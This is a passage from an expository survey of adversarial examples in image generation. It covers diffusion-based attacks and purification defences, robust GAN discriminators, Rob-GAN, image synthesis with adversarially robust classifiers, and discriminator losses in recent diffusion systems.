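Diffusion models have since replaced GANs in much of this work. A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that gradually adds random noise to an image. To make a new image, it starts from noise and removes a little at a time. According to *ScoreAdv* (2025), early attacks that altered a GAN's input noise, such as Zhao and colleagues', produced images of limited quality, and more recent unrestricted attacks use diffusion models. *ScoreAdv* steers the denoising steps towards an image that the attacked model gets wrong.

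Other diffusion-based attacks include *VENOM* (2025), which generates unrestricted examples from text, *NatADiff* (2025), which aims for natural-looking ones, and *IDATA* (August 2026), which is meant to transfer between classifiers. GANs are still in use. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) searches a GAN's noise space by evolving a population of candidates, much as Nguyen and colleagues evolved their fooling images.

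Human judges are still needed even with more realistic generators. *SCOOTER* (2025) provides a framework for checking unrestricted examples with paid participants and applies it to three diffusion-based attacks.

In 2022, Weili Nie, Chaowei Xiao (first author of the AdvGAN paper) and colleagues introduced DiffPure as a defence. It adds enough random noise to an image to overwhelm a small perturbation, removes the noise with a diffusion model, and then classifies the result. This approach is called purification. DiffPure's originally reported accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images was 70.64%, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), which also describes concerns that the randomness masks the gradient.

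DiffPure is hard to test for much the same reason as Defense-GAN. *ADBM* (2024) explains that its dozens of denoising steps take too much memory for an attacker to compute the full gradient easily, and concludes that earlier tests tailored to the defence "remained insufficient". The defence is also random, so the gradient differs each time it runs. *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024) therefore tests purifiers with a many-step attack that averages the gradient over several runs. It treats this attack as the hard case because earlier experiments had suggested that purification withstood most others.

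Purification is also slow. *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) reduced the time to a tenth of a second per ImageNet image, and tested its method against an attack designed for diffusion-based purifiers. One classifier's accuracy on the attacked images rose from 16.6% to 34.1%. Two others reached 49.1% and 53.9%, 6 to 9 percentage points higher than with DiffPure.

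## Robust classifiers that generate images, and discriminators that can be fooled

GANs were producing convincing faces by 2015, even though a discriminator is a classifier and invisible noise should fool it as easily as any other classifier. The generator is rewarded only for samples that the discriminator accepts as real, and adding the right noise seems much easier than learning to generate a face. Goodfellow and colleagues had this problem in mind when they warned in 2014 that GAN training could be inefficient.

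Liu, Xu and colleagues (2019) showed in *Adversarial symmetric GANs* that changes too small to see can make an ordinary GAN's discriminator misclassify real images. They altered each pixel by at most one brightness step.

### Why generators don't just learn noise

Part of the answer is that the discriminator keeps training. According to Liu and colleagues, a small update to the generator's weights changes a sample *G*(*z*) to roughly

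*G*(*z*) − *η* *J* *J*ᵀ *g*.

Here *g* is the gradient of the value function with respect to the sample's pixels, *η* is the step size, and *J* is the matrix of derivatives of the pixels with respect to the generator's weights. Without *J* *J*ᵀ, the update would be an ordinary gradient attack on the sample. Each update therefore produces something close to adversarial examples, which the discriminator then learns to label as generated. In this sense, every GAN already includes adversarial training on its fake images.

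This may not be enough by itself. In *Rob-GAN*, Liu and Hsieh (2018) argue that when the discriminator learns to recognise one adversarial pattern, the generator can easily find another, so the process could continue indefinitely. Nguyen and colleagues had found a similar problem on MNIST, where fifteen rounds of retraining did not make fooling images any harder to evolve.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the built-in adversarial training is fairly weak, because the generator improves its samples for one batch of noise and the discriminator then receives samples from a new batch. They think the unlimited supply of fake images compensates for this, since too few training examples is one reason classifiers are easy to fool. The supply of real images is limited, and the discriminator never trains on altered versions of them.

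The generator's shared weights also restrict it, because changing one image changes the others. Suppose the discriminator's score is linear with weights (2, −1), and the generator turns a noise value *z* into the sample (*az*, *bz*). To raise the score of the sample for *z* = 1, the generator should increase *a* and reduce *b*. For *z* = −1, it should do the opposite. If both values are equally common, no choice of *a* and *b* raises the average score, although an attacker could raise either score separately.

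But a slightly more flexible generator, with samples of the form (*az* + *c*, *bz* + *d*), can increase *c* and reduce *d*, which adds the same perturbation to every sample. Baluja and Fischer's attacking networks also used the same weights for every photograph, and the best one fooled an ImageNet classifier with fixed weights 92% of the time. Shared weights thus make adversarial noise harder to learn but don't rule it out, and the discriminator's continued training is probably the more important protection.

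### Limiting the discriminator's slope

Many GANs are further protected by a limit on how steeply the discriminator's output can change with its input. In 2017 Martin Arjovsky, Soumith Chintala and Léon Bottou introduced the Wasserstein GAN, or WGAN, whose discriminator has a slope of at most 1 everywhere. This limits the discriminator's Lipschitz constant, which Szegedy and colleagues had suggested penalising in classifiers.

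The original purpose of the limit was to give the generator a useful gradient. Zhou and Krähenbühl (2019), in *Don't Let Your Discriminator Be Fooled*, illustrate this with a GAN whose only data point is the number 0. The generator always outputs the same number, *θ*, and the discriminator multiplies its input by a weight *ψ* to get a score, which a sigmoid turns into a probability. With no limit on *ψ*, the discriminator can reject any *θ* other than 0 with near certainty. With *ψ* between −1 and 1, its confidence depends on how far *θ* is from 0. The table gives the value of the original GAN objective for the best discriminator in each case.

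| Generator's output *θ* | No limit on the slope | Slope of at most 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.69 | −0.82 |
| 1 | −0.69 | −1.01 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | −1.17 |
| 0 | −1.39 | −1.39 |

Without the limit, moving from 2 to 0.5 does not help the generator, so it has no gradient to follow. The limit makes every step towards 0 lower the value.

Zhou and Krähenbühl proved a more general result. Suppose that adding any perturbation smaller than *δ* to the generator's samples changes the discriminator's loss by less than *ε* on average. Then the perturbations cannot change the value of the generator's objective by more than *ε*, even if the discriminator adapts to them. This is because the best discriminator for the original samples does almost as well on the perturbed samples, so the best discriminator for the perturbed samples must do at least that well. The same argument works with the two sets of samples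 swapped.

Adding faint noise to its samples therefore gives a generator almost no advantage against such a discriminator. The theorem does not cover larger changes, so it does not rule out fooling images, which need not be close to any realistic image.

The result requires robustness only on average over generated samples, whereas a WGAN limits the discriminator's slope everywhere. It also applies to the original GAN objective and to others. Zhou and Krähenbühl point out that an earlier example from Arjovsky and colleagues, in which only the Wasserstein objective was continuous, depends on a discriminator with infinitely large weights.

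### Training discriminators to resist attack

Zhou and Krähenbühl tested two ways of making a discriminator robust. Their adversarial regularisation uses the gradient to find a small perturbation *v* of each generated image, and adds a penalty proportional to

(*D*(*G*(*z*)) − *D*(*G*(*z*) + *v*))²,

where *D* is the discriminator's score before the sigmoid. Robust feature matching instead penalises changes in the features that the discriminator computes just before its score.

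They measured image quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the features that a standard image classifier computes for real and generated images; lower is better. They compared their methods with adding random noise to the discriminator's input and with a gradient penalty, the usual way of limiting the slope in a WGAN. CelebA is a collection of celebrity face photographs.

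| Images and GAN objective | No protection | Random noise | Gradient penalty | Adversarial regularisation | Robust feature matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original | 34.25 | 32.28 | 30.22 | 24.06 | 24.50 |
| CIFAR-10, least squares | 32.03 | 32.89 | 29.72 | 27.42 | 25.22 |
| CIFAR-10, Wasserstein | 41.58 | 49.80 | 26.20 | 28.42 | 24.90 |
| CelebA, original | 34.63 | 14.23 | 19.61 | 12.04 | 12.15 |
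| CelebA, least squares | 36.27 | 14.06 | 21.56 | 15.60 | 11.45 |
| CelebA, Wasserstein | 53.50 | 19.41 | 16.12 | 14.16 | 13.40 |

Robust feature matching beat the gradient penalty in all six comparisons. It also made training less sensitive to the choice of objective, network design and training settings. Across 55 random combinations of these on CIFAR-10, it gave the best FID 37 times and the worst 3 times. Training without protection gave the best FID once and the worst 39 times.

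However, random noise did almost as well as adversarial regularisation on CelebA with the original objective, and better with the least-squares objective. When Zhou and Krähenbühl replaced their single gradient step with a stronger attack, either projected gradient descent or Carlini and Wagner's, the FID on CIFAR-10 was usually worse, which suggests that making the discriminator resist the strongest attacks is not what helps the generator most.

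Liu and Hsieh protected the real images instead. In Rob-GAN, an attacker perturbs each real image before the discriminator receives it, and the discriminator has to recognise the image as real anyway. The discriminator also identifies the class of the image. They argue that if its slope is at most *L_D*, and the generator's output changes by at most *L_G* per unit of change in its weights, then moving the discriminator's output from 0 to 1 requires a weight change of at least

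1 / (*L_D* × *L_G*).

With *L_G* = 1, the generator's weights have to move by at least 1 if *L_D* is 1, but may need to move by only 0.1 if *L_D* is 10. Liu and Hsieh conclude that a steep discriminator slows training, because the generator can fool it without changing much. But the formula gives only the smallest change that could work, so it shows that training could be slow without proving that it is.

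Their experiments are better evidence. They report that adding the attacker made training converge three to seven times as fast on photographs from 143 ImageNet classes. They judged the images by the Inception Score, which is high if a standard classifier is confident about each image and the images cover many classes. The conference version, *Rob-GAN* (2019), compares the method with SN-GAN, a leading GAN that limits the discriminator's slope by rescaling its weights. SN-GAN scored 11.5 on 64-pixel images and 28.2 on 128-pixel images. Rob-GAN exceeded these scores after 25 and 50 passes through the training data, respectively. It also used a new loss for the class labels, but adding the attacker sped up training with that loss too. One reason for caution is that Rob-GAN rewards its generator for images that a classifier can label, which is close to what the Inception Score measures.

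The generator also helped make the classifier more robust. Ordinary adversarial training protects a classifier much better near its training images than near new ones. Liu and Hsieh found that the slope of the loss stayed low around training images but kept growing around test images, so they used the generator to supply extra training images. On CIFAR-10, the classifier's accuracy under attacks that changed images by up to about 10 of 255 brightness steps rose from 23.58% to 30.25%, while its accuracy on unaltered images stayed nearly the same.

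Liu and colleagues also trained the discriminator on perturbed real images, and called their method AS-GAN. In one comparison it reduced a DCGAN's FID from 28.60 to 26.54, but each pass through the data took a third longer. Adding perturbed fake images reduced the FID only slightly further, to 26.24, which fits their view that GANs already train on similar images. They warn that if the perturbations are too large, the discriminator learns to accept damaged images as real.

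### Whether the 2014 worry was right

Li, Xia and colleagues (2020), in *A New Perspective on Stabilizing GANs training*, looked for generators that were already fooling their discriminators in this way. They searched for pairs of very similar generated images where the discriminator accepted one as real and rejected the other. In several kinds of GAN trained on CIFAR-10, they found that a large and unstable share of generated images had such a partner. They took this as evidence that generators produce adversarial examples by accident, and that this contributes to unstable training.

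The finding is suggestive, but any classifier gives different answers to similar images on either side of its decision boundary. If GAN training goes well, the discriminator's output approaches one half for all images, so more of them fall near that boundary. Pairs of similar images that get different answers would then be common even if the generator had learned no adversarial noise.

Their remedy, called direct adversarial training, perturbs both real and generated images. It improved the FID of one type of GAN by 10.5% to 13.2% on three collections of images. Li and colleagues also showed that for a real image that the discriminator scores correctly, a small perturbation has nearly the same effect on training as subtracting

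*ε*‖∇ₓ *g*(*D*(*x*))‖²

from the discriminator's objective, where *g* is the loss function and *ε* sets the size of the perturbation. This is a gradient penalty. When the discriminator is wrong about the image, the sign reverses and the term no longer penalises the slope. Training a discriminator on attacked images is therefore partly another way of limiting its slope.

This makes the cause of the improvement hard to identify. Limiting the slope helps even in the GAN whose data are a single number, where there are no images and so no invisible noise. The experiments are good evidence that fragile discriminators make GAN training slower and less reliable, as Goodfellow and colleagues feared, but weaker evidence that adversarial noise is the main reason. The most direct support for that explanation comes from pictures of the gradients. Liu and colleagues plotted an ordinary discriminator's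 gradient for photographs of faces, and it looked like static. The gradient from a discriminator trained on perturbed real images showed the outlines of faces.

### Generating images with a robust classifier

If a robust network's gradient contains the outline of a face, it might be possible to generate images by following that gradient, without training a generator at all. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, did this with a standard network design, ResNet-50. They trained it to classify photographs using Mądry and colleagues' method, with perturbations of length up to 3 for ImageNet and 0.5 for CIFAR-10. To make an image of a class *y*, they then followed these steps:

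1. Fit a normal distribution to the training images of that class, using their average and the correlations between pixels.
2. Draw a random image *x*₀ from this distribution. It is blurry but has plausible colours for the class.
3. Compute the input gradient of the classifier's loss for class *y*, and take a step that lowers the loss.
4. If the image is now more than a set distance from *x*₀, move it back to that distance.
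5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the image has undergone 60 steps.

This is the many-step attack from adversarial training, except that it starts from a blurry image and is allowed to change it much more. The limit for ImageNet was 40, about thirteen times the largest perturbation used in training. The results looked like photographs of dogs, birds and insects. Experiments showed that a classifier trained to resist small changes also gives useful directions over such distances, but nothing in its training guarantees this.

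The table compares the Inception Scores with those of two GANs.

| Images | Real images | BigGAN | WGAN with gradient penalty | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11.2 | 9.22 | 8.4 | 7.5 |
| ImageNet | 331.9 | 233.1 | 11.6 | 259.0 |

The robust classifier did worse than both GANs on CIFAR-10 but beat BigGAN, then the leading GAN, on ImageNet. The ImageNet scores are not strictly comparable, because the images differ in size and BigGAN's score falls to 166.5 at 128 pixels.

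Unlike the Inception Score, the FID favored BigGAN on ImageNet, with 7.4 against 36.0 for the robust classifier (lower is better). Santurkar and colleagues offer a good explanation. The robust classifier's images are essentially adversarial examples, which transfer between networks, so they also make the classifier behind the Inception Score overconfident. A GAN's training objective is closer to what the FID measures. BigGAN's images were therefore probably more realistic, and the robust classifier's Inception Score was high partly because its images fooled the scoring network.

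The same classifier could fill in missing parts of photographs and turn rough sketches into realistic animals, even though it identified only 45% of ImageNet photographs correctly. The results depended on what the classifier had learned. Santurkar and colleagues trained one classifier to tell horses from zebras, with a limit on the change to each pixel. It seemed to associate horses with blue sky, and it failed to turn zebras into horses.

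### Why an ordinary classifier gives noise

The same search on an ordinary classifier produces an image that the classifier assigns to the target class but that looks almost unchanged to a person. Santurkar and colleagues attribute this to features that people cannot see. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using any pattern that predicts the class, however faint.

Suppose zebras differ from horses in two features. The "stripes" feature is 1 for zebras and −1 for horses, and a faint texture feature is 0.1 for zebras and −0.1 for horses. An ordinary classifier might use the weights (1, 10), so that both features contribute equally and a zebra scores 1 × 1 + 10 × 0.1 = 2. The gradient of the score points almost entirely along the texture feature. A perturbation of length 0.2 against the gradient lowers the score to just below zero, so the classifier classifies the image as a horse, although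 the stripes have barely changed.

Adversarial training with perturbations of that size makes the texture useless, because the attacker can always reverse it. A classifier that ignores the texture, with weights (1, 0), gives the zebra a score of 1, and the same attack lowers this only to 0.8. Changing the classifier's answer now requires removing the stripes, as a person would to turn a picture of a zebra into one of a horse.

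Researchers disagree on the details. *MAGIC* (2022) describes the view that adversarial training makes a classifier learn higher-level features, and a conjecture by Kim and colleagues that it keeps the classifier's gradients closer to the set of realistic images. The two may be compatible. *MAGIC* uses a "quasi-robust" classifier, trained against perturbations small enough that it remains accurate, and finds that the classifier's gradients become more structured as the permitted perturbation grows.

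Gradients from robust classifiers can also improve other generative models. In 2021 Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol steered a diffusion model towards a chosen class by adding an ordinary classifier's input gradient at each denoising step. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) replaced that classifier with an adversarially trained one that could handle noisy images, and reported more informative gradients and better images.

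### A classifier as a generative model

Will Grathwohl and colleagues gave a mathematical reason in 2019 for treating a classifier as a generative model. With *s_y*(*x*) as the score for class *y*, a classifier's probabilities are

*p*(*y* | *x*) = *e*^(*s_y*(*x*)) / Σ *e*^(*s_k*(*x*)),

where the sum runs over all the classes *k*. Adding the same number to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged. Scores of (2, 0) and (7, 5) both give the first class a probability of 88%, so ordinary training has no use for their overall level. Grathwohl and colleagues used it to represent how probable the image itself is:

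*p*(*x*) = Σ *e*^(*s_k*(*x*)) / *Z*

This is the formula for a Boltzmann machine, with the energy *E*(*x*) = −log Σ *e*^(*s_k*(*x*)). An image with scores of (7, 5) is *e*⁵ (about 148) times as probable as one with scores of (2, 0).

The formula applies to any classifier, but the probabilities are meaningless unless training makes them fit the data. Grathwohl and colleagues trained one network both to classify images and to fit the data. It could also generate new images, and it resisted adversarial examples better than an ordinary classifier did. To generate an image, they repeatedly followed the input gradient of log *p*(*x*) and added a little random noise. *Z* is the same for every image, so it does not affect this gradient. But training still needed such samples at every step and was often unstable. Much the same difficulty had led Goodfellow to look for an alternative to Boltzmann machines.

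The energy-based interpretation helps explain why following a classifier's input gradient might lead to realistic images, but it doesn't fully explain the results of Santurkar and colleagues. They minimised −log *p*(*y* | *x*), which is the same for class scores of (2, 0) and (7, 5), so they weren't optimising the probability of the image itself.

In 2025 Xuwang Yin and colleagues combined the two approaches. They replaced the random sampling with a gradient attack on the network's energy, and trained the network both to tell the resulting images from real ones and to classify under attack. This is close to a GAN in which the attack replaces the generator and one network serves as both classifier and discriminator.

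### GAN losses since diffusion models

In his 2025 interview with Bauman, Goodfellow said that other methods had superseded GANs, largely because they did not need a second network in the inner loop of training. His friends in the bar had objected to GANs for needing one. But he added that adversarial training, by which he meant training against a discriminator, was still part of many image generators.

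Some of the best-known systems support him. Latent diffusion models, the family that includes Stable Diffusion, generate a compressed version of an image, which a separate network turns into pixels. Robin Rombach and colleagues trained that network partly against a discriminator, which helps keep fine detail sharp.

Discriminators have also helped reduce the dozens of denoising steps a diffusion model ordinarily needs. In 2023 Axel Sauer and colleagues at Stability AI retrained a diffusion model to work in one to four steps, using one loss from a discriminator and another that penalized departures from the original model's output. In January 2025 Shanchuan Lin and colleagues at ByteDance trained a video model against a discriminator to produce a two-second clip in a single step.

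These examples show that GAN losses remained useful in leading systems, but they don't show how many systems use them. The task is also easier than it was in 2014, because the generator starts as a trained diffusion model that already produces realistic images. But the discriminator still needs protection. To keep training stable, Lin and colleagues added faint random noise to real videos and penalised the discriminator when its output changed.
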